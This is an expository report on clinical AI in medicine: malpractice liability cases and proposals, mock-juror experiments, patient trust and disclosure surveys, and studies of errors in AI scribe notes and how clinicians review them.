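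Both kinds of missed bleed can lead to a lawsuit, but a doctor who follows a false alarm is less likely to be sued, because the harm from an unnecessary scan or biopsy is usually too small to be worth suing over. A doctor who is unsure therefore has a legal reason to go along with the flag and order more tests, a practice known as defensive medicine. The patient goes through the tests and the worry, and everyone pays for the tests.

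For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians about a hypothetical AI system that recommends drug doses. The physicians thought their own clinical judgment was still the best protection for patients and for themselves. They also worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's answer in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how to document their decisions once an AI recommendation was in the record. Because the sample was so small and most of the physicians were still in training, we can't tell from it how common these worries are.

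### The heart-screening case in Alabama

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, a lawsuit brought by Joshua Sampson's widow. Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015 to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that had killed his father eight months earlier. Less than three weeks after the clinic gave him his results, he collapsed at home and died of a different congenital heart condition. The full opinion is on Justia.

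Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran a series of up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. Sampson's heart ultrasound was labelled normal. HeartWise had the measurements but apparently not the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health.

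The widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors for negligence, but the claim against HeartWise failed. Under its licence agreement with HeartWise, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded from the agreement that HeartWise was responsible for supplying the software, entering the numbers correctly and sending back the report, while the doctors were responsible for interpreting the scan, making the diagnosis and referring the patient to a specialist. Sampson was not a party to the agreement, but the court used it to help decide what HeartWise owed him.

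This result is attractive for companies that sell clinical AI, because a clause that leaves the final decision to the clinician is easy to add. But the clause was only one of several reasons the claim failed. The widow neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly or that its software used inaccurate rules. Her own expert, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for using the programme on a man of 29 when its design suited people in their fifties. Both sides also agreed that HeartWise was not a health care provider under Alabama's malpractice statute, which governs claims about medical care. A patient with good evidence that the software was faulty might do better, even against a developer with the same contract.

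The contract also didn't protect HeartWise from claims about its advertising. There was evidence that Sampson's family had looked at the company's website before booking, and the court allowed a claim that HeartWise had fraudulently exaggerated what its tests could detect. A developer that tells hospitals its product is only a tool, but tells patients that it finds hidden heart disease, could face a similar claim.

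The court did not decide whether the doctors were negligent. It sent that claim back to the lower court because the judge there had dismissed it without a request from the doctors. The case shows how a developer can escape a negligence claim, but not that the doctors had to pay instead.

### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' views of a radiologist's mistake. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a malpractice case. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage, and the rest read about one who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the case involved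 AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

A follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026 used the brain bleed case again. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers randomly gave 282 people one of two versions. In both, an AI flagged the scan and the radiologist missed the bleed. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other.

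These are the main results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors read | Share against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| **NEJM AI, 2025** | |
| No AI in the case | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| **Nature Health, 2026** | |
| Radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's flag | Nearly 75% |
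| Radiologist read it before and after the flag | 53% |

The figures for the first experiment come from Nonalgorithmic, except the 50.0%, which comes from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. If the five groups were about equal, about 130 people judged each version, so each percentage could easily be off by about eight points. The rise from 56.3% to 72.9% is probably too large to be chance, but the gaps between 56.3%, 50.0% and 48.8% could be. A correct flag therefore made things worse for the radiologist, and telling people about the false alarms reversed that effect. An AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little or no protection.

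In the lung cancer case, people were also more likely to side with the patient against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the cancer (78.7%) than when the AI had missed it (63.5%). Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist may be in more legal trouble for missing an abnormality that AI found than for missing one without AI.

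The result on false alarms is useful to defence lawyers, but jurors may misread the false-alarm figure. Suppose the software checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 19 of the bleeds and 19 healthy scans. Half of its flags are false, yet it is right about 98% of the scans. The radiologist's lawyer would tell the jury about the 50% and the patient's lawyer about the 98%. But the 50% also means that a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is surely a reason for the radiologist to look again. It is therefore a little odd that the figure made jurors more lenient.

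In the 2026 experiment, the earlier reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors may have seen it as a sign of effort or independent judgment, but the researchers didn't explore why it mattered to them. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read every scan before they see the AI's result, but that takes time, which some hospitals bought the software to save.

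Experiments like these are good at isolating the effect of one detail, because the versions are otherwise the same and each participant reads one at random. Real cases can't provide this information, since most malpractice claims settle in private and the rest take years. The experiments are less good at predicting verdicts, because participants read a short account, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses for both sides and has to agree on an answer. The participants were also all adults living in the United States whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. The differences between the versions therefore matter more than the percentages themselves, and the 72.9% is not a radiologist's chance of losing in court. The results may still influence real cases, because lawyers decide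 whether to settle partly by guessing what a jury would think.

### The clinician as a liability sink

A heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that a clinician who has the final say over an AI recommendation can do the same with legal blame. (Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, England, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

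Their argument begins with how little the clinician controls. A doctor can accept or override an AI system's recommendation to start a diabetic patient on insulin. But the doctor did not choose the training data and may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The recommendation may also make the doctor doubt their own assessment. If the patient is harmed, the law may still hold the doctor accountable for the decision.

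The clinician is also the easiest person to sue. To win against a doctor, the patient has to show that a competent doctor would have acted differently, which is familiar ground for the courts. To win against the developer under English product liability law, the patient has to find and prove a defect in software that even its developer may not fully understand. The main statute dates from 1987 and seems not to cover software sold without hardware. It also lets producers argue that nobody could have known about the defect at the time. (The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that does count software as a product, but it does not apply in Britain.)

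An employed doctor usually won't have to pay personally. Under vicarious liability, the hospital pays for its employee's negligence, which also gives the patient a defendant with money. But the hospital is liable in this way only if the court finds the doctor at fault. That finding can do the doctor lasting damage, and Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in serious incidents sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress. The hospital or doctor can try to recover some of the money from the developer, but this is difficult for the same reasons, and the developer's contract may rule it out.

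Some American evidence suggests that people blame the doctor most. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers, writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to people's belief that the physician controls how the technology is used.

That belief is often correct, though. The clinician who signs is the last person to see the output before it affects the patient, and usually the only one who has met them. A developer can make an AI scribe more accurate on average but can't know that a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. If doctors were never liable for mistakes in notes they had signed, some would stop reading the notes, and their patients would lose that check.

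How much blame a clinician deserves for missing an AI error depends on what they could see. It is fair to blame a doctor for missing a symptom the AI invented in the note of a visit that has just ended. It is much less fair to blame them for missing a gap in a chart summary or a bias in the training data. Clinicians also often miss errors they could have caught, because of automation bias.

Negligence law expects doctors to notice the software errors that a reasonable colleague would have noticed, not to guarantee that the software is right. In theory, then, a doctor is not at fault for an error that nobody could have detected. But the doctor may still spend years defending the case before jurors who know exactly where the error was. If the doctor wins and the developer's contract protects it from liability, the injured patient may get nothing from either of them. This serious problem tends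 to get little attention in the liability-sink argument.

### Two proposals to move the blame

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under the proposal, patients would claim against the manufacturer or vendor instead of suing the doctor for malpractice. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

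An AMA issue brief divides responsibility between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, on the grounds that physicians don't control much of how these tools work (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause can make a hospital pay the vendor's costs if a patient sues, which would protect the vendor even more than HeartWise's contract did.

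The proposal would at least give the patient somebody with insurance to sue. A doctors' association could be expected to ask for it, but it fits a little awkwardly with the policies the AMA adopted in June, which call for AI to remain under physicians' oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). It is reasonable to want doctors to have the final say, but it is then harder to explain why somebody else should pay for their mistakes.

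Whom the shield protects would depend largely on what "as intended" means. Most clinical AI comes with an instruction to check its output. If intended use includes that check, a doctor who missed an obvious error did not use the product as intended, and the shield would protect only careful doctors. If it just means using a diagnostic tool for diagnosis, the shield would also protect doctors who never read the output.

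Under Utah's draft law on clinical AI, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, neither using AI nor declining to use it is in itself a breach of the standard of care. When a clinician relies on an output that turns out to be wrong, the court presumes that the clinician met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can defeat the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

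A doctor might prescribe a dose that an AI tool calculated from an outdated kidney test. If the screen showed only the dose, the presumption would probably protect the doctor. If it also showed that the test was two years old, the patient's lawyer would have a good argument that a reasonable doctor would have ordered a new one. The protection therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to display. A doctor might be legally safer with a tool that shows less, which is a bad incentive, although the presumption would not protect the developer or the hospital that chose the tool.

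The presumption comes close to what negligence law already requires, since the patient has to prove breach anyway. It may mainly focus the trial on whether anyone could have seen the error, and perhaps persuade some patients' lawyers to sue the hospital or developer instead. The draft leaves juries to decide what was "reasonably detectable", and jurors who know how a case ended may well think the error was obvious.

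Utah's presumption covers a clinician who acts on a wrong output, but it does not appear to cover one who overrides a correct output, which is the situation Bernstein's mock jurors judged most harshly. That clinician appears to have only the general rule that not using AI isn't a breach in itself. A Utah radiologist who doubts a flag would therefore have slightly more legal reason than before to go along with it.

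The draft is stricter about systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. Whoever controls such a system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or switch off the system. A hospital that sets up the system might count as one. A patient could recover the full amount from any one controller, who would then be left to pursue the others.

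Doctronic, the company whose AI has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, would be an example. The pilot covers patients with chronic conditions, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. If the system renewed a drug that a patient's failing kidneys could no longer clear, the patient could sue Doctronic much as they would sue a doctor. Under the draft, the company's agreement with the state could not waive that liability.

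In Alabama, HeartWise escaped liability partly because it was not a health care provider. Utah's draft would remove that defence, but only for systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the output. HeartWise's report went to a doctor first, so a similar company in Utah could still argue that the diagnosis was the doctor's job. Developers would therefore have a strong financial reason to have a clinician review the output, even if that clinician has no time to check it properly. The draft's definition of meaningful review excludes review by overloaded clinicians, which is meant to stop a nominal check from counting.

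The AMA's proposal would help doctors more because it would move the whole claim to someone else. Utah's looks fairer to patients because it keeps doctors responsible for errors they should have noticed and gives patients more people to sue when no clinician was involved. Neither is law, and either might change doctors' behaviour less than its supporters hope. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that changes in malpractice policy have done little to change their perception of it, so a radiologist who fears being sued may keep ordering extra scans whatever the statute says.

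## What patients expect and why their trust depends on a clinician

Most patients want a clinician to check AI output, which gives clinicians a reason to check it beyond fear of lawsuits and discipline. There is a good argument that these patients are right. Patients usually can't judge medical advice themselves, so they depend on somebody who can. They also need that person to be accountable for what happens to them, which a device can't be. A clinician who passes on AI output is therefore vouching for it, and can't do so honestly without checking it. Philosophers dispute parts of this argument, and experiments on the public only partly support it.

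### Why patients can't check for themselves

Patients can tell whether a clinic's reply is clear and kind, but usually not whether the dose in it is right. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a 2024 study, compared how satisfied people were with answers to medical questions and how clinicians rated the same answers. People were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, but clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest for information quality and empathy.

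People also tend to believe advice that fits what they already think. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice, particularly when the risk was high. Whether the advice was intuitive mattered more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI. Patients may therefore accept wrong advice that sounds like common sense and reject correct advice that doesn't, such as advice to keep a painful back moving.

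Patients accept this uncertainty because they believe that doctors and nurses have the right skills and want to help. According to *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*, this combination justifies patients in making themselves vulnerable. Software may have the skills, but it is much harder to say that it wants to help.

### Trust and reliance

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and illustrates the difference by comparing a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. The patient, who has a painful chronic illness, makes an appointment with the GP who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she can help. Both men expect someone to behave in a certain way, but only the patient trusts that person.

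Philosophers have explained the difference by motive and by obligation. On the first account, the patient believes that the GP cares about his interests, while the burglar knows that the homeowner isn't going out for his sake. On the second, the patient thinks the GP ought to help and can blame her if she doesn't try, while the burglar only predicts what the homeowner will do. Hatherley thinks AI can't be trusted on either account, because it has no motives and it makes no sense to blame software for a missed diagnosis, even if the patient dies. People would blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician.

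Hatherley accepts that AI would have little effect on trust if it remained a tool like a stethoscope, because patients would trust the doctor who interpreted its output. In *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025) write that patients who have an X-ray typically trust the person reading the image and don't question the machine.

*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* found in interviews that patients' trust in the AI rested on good past care and on professionals' expertise and accountability. One man explained his confidence in the staff by describing his hernia operation, his new knee joint and his shoulder.

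Sagona and colleagues point out, though, that doctors are less able to vouch for AI than for an X-ray machine, because they may not know when the AI is biased or in which direction.

A patient who gets a message signed by their doctor will assume that the doctor has read it. If the doctor approved the draft in two seconds, that trust is misplaced, and the patient may be worse off than with an unsigned message, which they might have questioned. Even doctors who read carefully miss some errors. The argument from trust therefore supports a signature only when it follows a review that has a realistic chance of finding a mistake, which is roughly what Utah's draft law would require.

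### Does it matter whether patients can trust AI?

In *Medical AI*, a reply in the same journal, Mainz (2023) makes three objections to Hatherley. One is that some accounts of trust don't require motives. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, counts an artificial agent as trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. *Trust in Medical AI* similarly separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. This is largely a dispute about how to define trust, and software can't apologise or lose its licence under any definition.

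Mainz's more serious objection is that it hardly matters that patients can't trust an algorithm as they would trust a person, because they mostly care whether it is accurate and consistent. Mainz compares criticising AI on these grounds to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back.

Many people seem to care about more than accuracy. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes a survey by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a health care provider. Most preferred the human provider even when this meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people can be wrong about what is good for them, so it doesn't refute Mainz.

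Patients can't tell which algorithms are reliable, so they have to trust a person or organisation to judge this competently and tell them honestly. They still need to trust someone when an algorithm is reliable, but its reliability may change who that is. Sagona and colleagues mention the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose precise mechanism is still unclear. People trust it because of clinical trials, regulation and decades of use, and nobody expects a doctor to inspect each tablet. An AI tool with a comparable record might not need a doctor to inspect each output either.

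Mainz's last objection is that trust by itself creates no obligations. In the paper's example, a patient will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it, and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that it was an option. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust morally obliges the doctor to stay silent. That seems right, but it only slightly weakens the case for review, because a doctor's duty to check comes from the job and the licence, and applies even to patients who don't trust the doctor.

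### If the AI is better than its reviewer

Hatherley and Mainz both quote the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, and agree with them that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdicts with it. This complicates the case for clinician review. Mainz concludes that doctors must follow an algorithm that consistently outperforms them. Hatherley worries that patients would then be trusting a doctor whose judgment no longer decided anything.

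A reviewer who always agrees with the AI adds nothing to its accuracy, and one who disagrees can reduce it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 40 out of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer corrects 15 of its mistakes but also changes 25 right answers to wrong ones, errors rise to 50. If the reviewer corrects 25 mistakes and introduces 15, errors fall to 30. Review therefore improves accuracy only when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still do this, as long as they make different mistakes.

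Clinicians can spoil good AI answers when they review them. Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026), in *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, note that physicians who are reluctant to follow AI diagnostic systems generally diagnose less well as a result. They also expect that in fields such as dermatology and radiology, the physician may only validate the algorithm's results.

If clinicians' review makes care less accurate, patients' trust is a poor reason to keep it, because patients would get worse diagnoses just to feel better about who made them. But a tool that is better on average may still be worse for some patients, as Berz argues about negligence. Some medical decisions also depend on more than accuracy. An AI might correctly predict that chemotherapy would give someone three more months, but whether those months are worth the side effects depends on the patient, who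 may want to talk it through with a person.

Patients would still need someone to answer for the AI's mistakes, but that could be a hospital or a developer rather than the person who reviews each output. Utah's draft proposes this for systems that act on their own.

### What patients say they want

Surveys consistently find that patients want human review, although the level of comfort with AI varies between surveys. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Translation was the most popular of the eight tasks it covered, with 52% open to AI with a final human review and 26% open to AI on its own. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims by itself, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

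In the same survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that over half of Americans in a Gallup survey published in November were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. The promise of an override probably explains some of the difference, though the surveys used different questions and samples. Clinicians appear to underestimate how open patients are. Patients were also more comfortable with such decisions than doctors were, provided that human oversight remained, according to Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

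Patients in hospitals and clinics give similar answers. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients of an urban safety-net system, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Of these patients, 82% said clinician oversight was critical to their trust, and 92% said transparency was. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis.

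People have not obviously become more open to AI as it has improved. In a poll of 1,007 adults by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. Gallup found much lower use in a larger survey published the same month: 25% had ever used AI for health information or advice, and only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. The polls can't both be right about how common such use is, unless it rose very quickly between them or people understood the questions differently. But both suggest that people use AI they don't fully trust, perhaps because a chatbot is free and always available, and some people who want a clinician's review aren't willing to wait or pay for it.

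Trust in AI also seems to follow trust in the institution that uses it. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,039 US adults in mid-2023. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

In one survey, people with high general trust in the health system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. (If 20% of the low-trust group trusted the system with AI, that would imply about 52% of the high-trust group did.) People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about a third lower odds of trusting it. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference. These results fit the view that patients place their trust in people and institutions, and give little reason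 to think that explaining the algorithm would help much. But the survey can't show that winning back patients' trust in a hospital would also persuade them to accept its AI.

These surveys measure openness, comfort and trust, which aren't the same thing. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 defined trust explicitly, and no two used the same definition.

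### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

Experiments can show how people react to AI when nobody asks them directly what they think of it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The advertisements either made no mention of AI or added that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

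| What people rated | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating. The effects were fairly small, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) between 0.16 and 0.41. At 0.41, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw no mention of AI would give a higher rating than a random person who saw one, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

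The three AI groups did not differ significantly, so a doctor who used AI for paperwork seemed to lose about as much trust as one who used it to diagnose. People may have been reacting to the word "AI" more than to any particular risk. They were also judging a stranger from little more than an advertisement. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* found that most participants in focus groups about AI in heart care would not think less of their own doctor for using it. Some thought it would show that the doctor was keeping up to date. The length of the relationship mattered, which suggests that a new patient would be harder to reassure.

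Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its label. In late 2023 they sent hypothetical message exchanges to a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 members responded. The messages concerned a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, which was labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. The researchers combined authors and labels at random, so some people read an AI reply labelled as human or a human reply labelled as AI.

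People rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones, by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But people were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply was labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, regardless of who wrote it. The label's effect didn't vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

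On these averages, a reply written by AI and labelled as such would still score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human, because disclosure lowered scores by less than the AI's writing raised them. The respondents were mostly well educated and had volunteered to advise the health system, so other patients might react more strongly to disclosure.

### Whether review restores the trust

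An earlier experiment found no sign that people trust AI advice more when a doctor has reviewed it, as we would expect if trust depended on a clinician. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people written answers to patients' questions about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a doctor, to an AI, or to both.

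Their first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated advice labelled as a doctor's as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than advice labelled as AI's. Advice labelled as coming from a doctor and AI together did no better than AI alone, scoring below the doctor's for both reliability (d = 0.29) and empathy (d = 0.26). A second study, of 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern, and also found that people were less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). ChatGPT had in fact written all the answers and a physician had edited them, so only the combined label was accurate.

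This seems to conflict with the surveys, in which people clearly prefer reviewed AI to AI alone. One explanation is that survey respondents could compare the two, while each participant in the experiment saw only one label and may have noticed little beyond the word "AI". The label for reviewed AI also described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had "revised and supplemented", which makes the doctor sound like an editor. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more after being assured that humans would still make the decisions. Mertz and colleagues also include a German trial on prostate cancer in which patients trusted AI more when a physician controlled it.

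A clinician's review probably restores some trust, but only if patients understand that the clinician made the decision. A line saying that a doctor has reviewed the text may not be enough. None of the labelling experiments tested people's reactions to advice from their own doctor about their own illness, where such a line might matter more. The experiments also used AI from 2023, or no AI, and people's views may have changed since.

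### What to tell patients

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of US adults considered it extremely or very important that their provider tell them about using AI in their care. Respondents cared more about being told when AI was used for medical decisions than for office work.

Clinics have some reason not to tell patients when they use AI, since an AI label makes people slightly less satisfied and the mention of AI may put off new patients. Cavalier and colleagues still favour disclosure. They argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that clinicians already have more power than patients and shouldn't add to that power by hiding things. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby is more doubtful that disclosure would be useful, because a bare notice that a clinic uses AI may mean little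 to patients, and a full account of its risks and technical details could overwhelm them.

A short statement of what the AI and the clinician each did would avoid most of this problem. A patient who reads "AI drafted this reply, and Dr Patel read and corrected it" can see who is responsible without an explanation of language models. Patients who want more detail can ask. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to hear about AI, which is ethically attractive but would be hard for a clinic to organise.

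The wording of a disclosure matters because it can be technically true and still mislead. When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five disclosures, the most common first choice (33%) named Dr. T. as the author, "with the support of automated tools". That wording is fair if the doctor rewrote half the draft, but close to a lie if the doctor sent it without changes. Patients may have liked it because it gives the doctor most of the credit.

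Leaving out the label can also mislead patients. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between messages labelled as human and messages with no label, and suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. California's rule exempts reviewed messages from the AI disclaimer, so patients who correctly believe that a clinician has read a message may also wrongly assume that a person wrote it. Being right about the review matters more for their safety, but there is no good reason to leave them mistaken about who wrote the message.

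Trust always requires honesty, and it also requires review whenever patients have reason to think a clinician has reviewed the answers they receive. They have reason to think so with nearly every unlabeled message from their doctor. If a clinic sends AI answers under a doctor's name and nobody has read them, it betrays its patients' trust even if every word is correct. A service deceives nobody if it says plainly that no clinician has read its answers and names the company responsible for mistakes, because patients can then decide how far to rely on it.

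Telling patients that no clinician has checked an answer is not enough if they have no real choice. Someone who can't afford a doctor, or would wait three months for one, may accept unreviewed advice without trusting it, and the notice then protects the clinic more than the patient. Jackson (2026), in *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, calls for guidelines on informed consent. Jackson also wants health care leaders and AI developers to agree on checkpoints for physician review and on who is accountable before clinics use a tool, and wants patients to keep access to human providers, particularly when they need empathy.

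## What a clinician does when checking a note, a message or a diagnosis

A clinician checks a draft note mainly by comparing it with what happened in the consultation. When checking a suggested diagnosis, they also have to judge whether it is sound and fits the patient. An alarm from a risk score may come without reasons, so the clinician has to work out how much it should change their mind.

### Checking a draft note

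A careful check of an AI scribe's draft goes roughly like this:

1. Before opening the draft, recall why the patient came, what the examination showed and what the two of you agreed to do.
2. Read the whole draft, asking of each statement whether somebody said it or you found it.
3. Look for anything important that is missing.
4. Correct the errors and add what the microphone could not pick up.
5. Make sure the note is in the right patient's record, then sign it.

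The fourth step matters because scribes work from sound alone. *Beyond human ears* points out that they miss body language and visible distress. They also miss a physical examination unless the doctor describes it aloud. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the GPs said the tool got the physical examination wrong, so they typed that part themselves. They had to adjust nearly every draft, and drafts tended to be worse for phone calls, follow-up visits and patients who switched between languages.

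In *Lost in ‘transcription’*, an article for the Australian medical insurer MDA National, McDonald (2026) gives the example of Anna, a 42-year-old who comes for a check eight weeks after knee surgery. On her way out, she mentions that her left calf has hurt for five days. The doctor finds the calf swollen and tender, diagnoses a likely clot in a deep vein, starts her on the blood thinner apixaban and arranges follow-up. Anna later complains to the regulator, and the doctor goes back to the scribe's note.

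The note is tidy, but it wrongly states that Anna reported her left calf was 3.5 cm larger than her right. The doctor measured that. The note also names her employer, which a progress note rarely needs, and does not record her consent to the AI transcription.

McDonald lists these problems, but comparing the note with the consultation reveals others. The plan mentions "anticoagulant medication" without naming apixaban, and leaves out the follow-up. The note also doesn't record that Anna had never had a clot before. The next doctor to treat her would need these details far more than the name of her employer. McDonald prints only an extract, however, so the full note might have included them.

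### The errors in AI drafts

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of errors in 450 notes on mock GP consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly varying the instructions they gave to GPT-4. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The team called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

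They divided hallucinations into four types:

| Type | What the model does | Share of hallucinations | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds something with no basis in the transcript | 43% | The plan includes a blood test that nobody mentioned |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact | 30% | The patient has chest pain, and the note says "no chest pain" |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | 17% | The note lists a cream for eczema as treatment for back pain |
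| Causality | Gives a cause that nobody stated | 10% | The note blames headaches on stress at work |

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. The two rates are hard to compare because a transcript has nearly four times as many sentences as a note. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but major omissions were more than three times as common.

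A note has about 29 sentences, so at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get about eight hallucinations, three or four of them major.

These rates, though, combine results from good and bad set-ups, so they are not the rates of any single product. One of the best set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. A worse one, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. In one experiment, notes that clinicians wrote themselves had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

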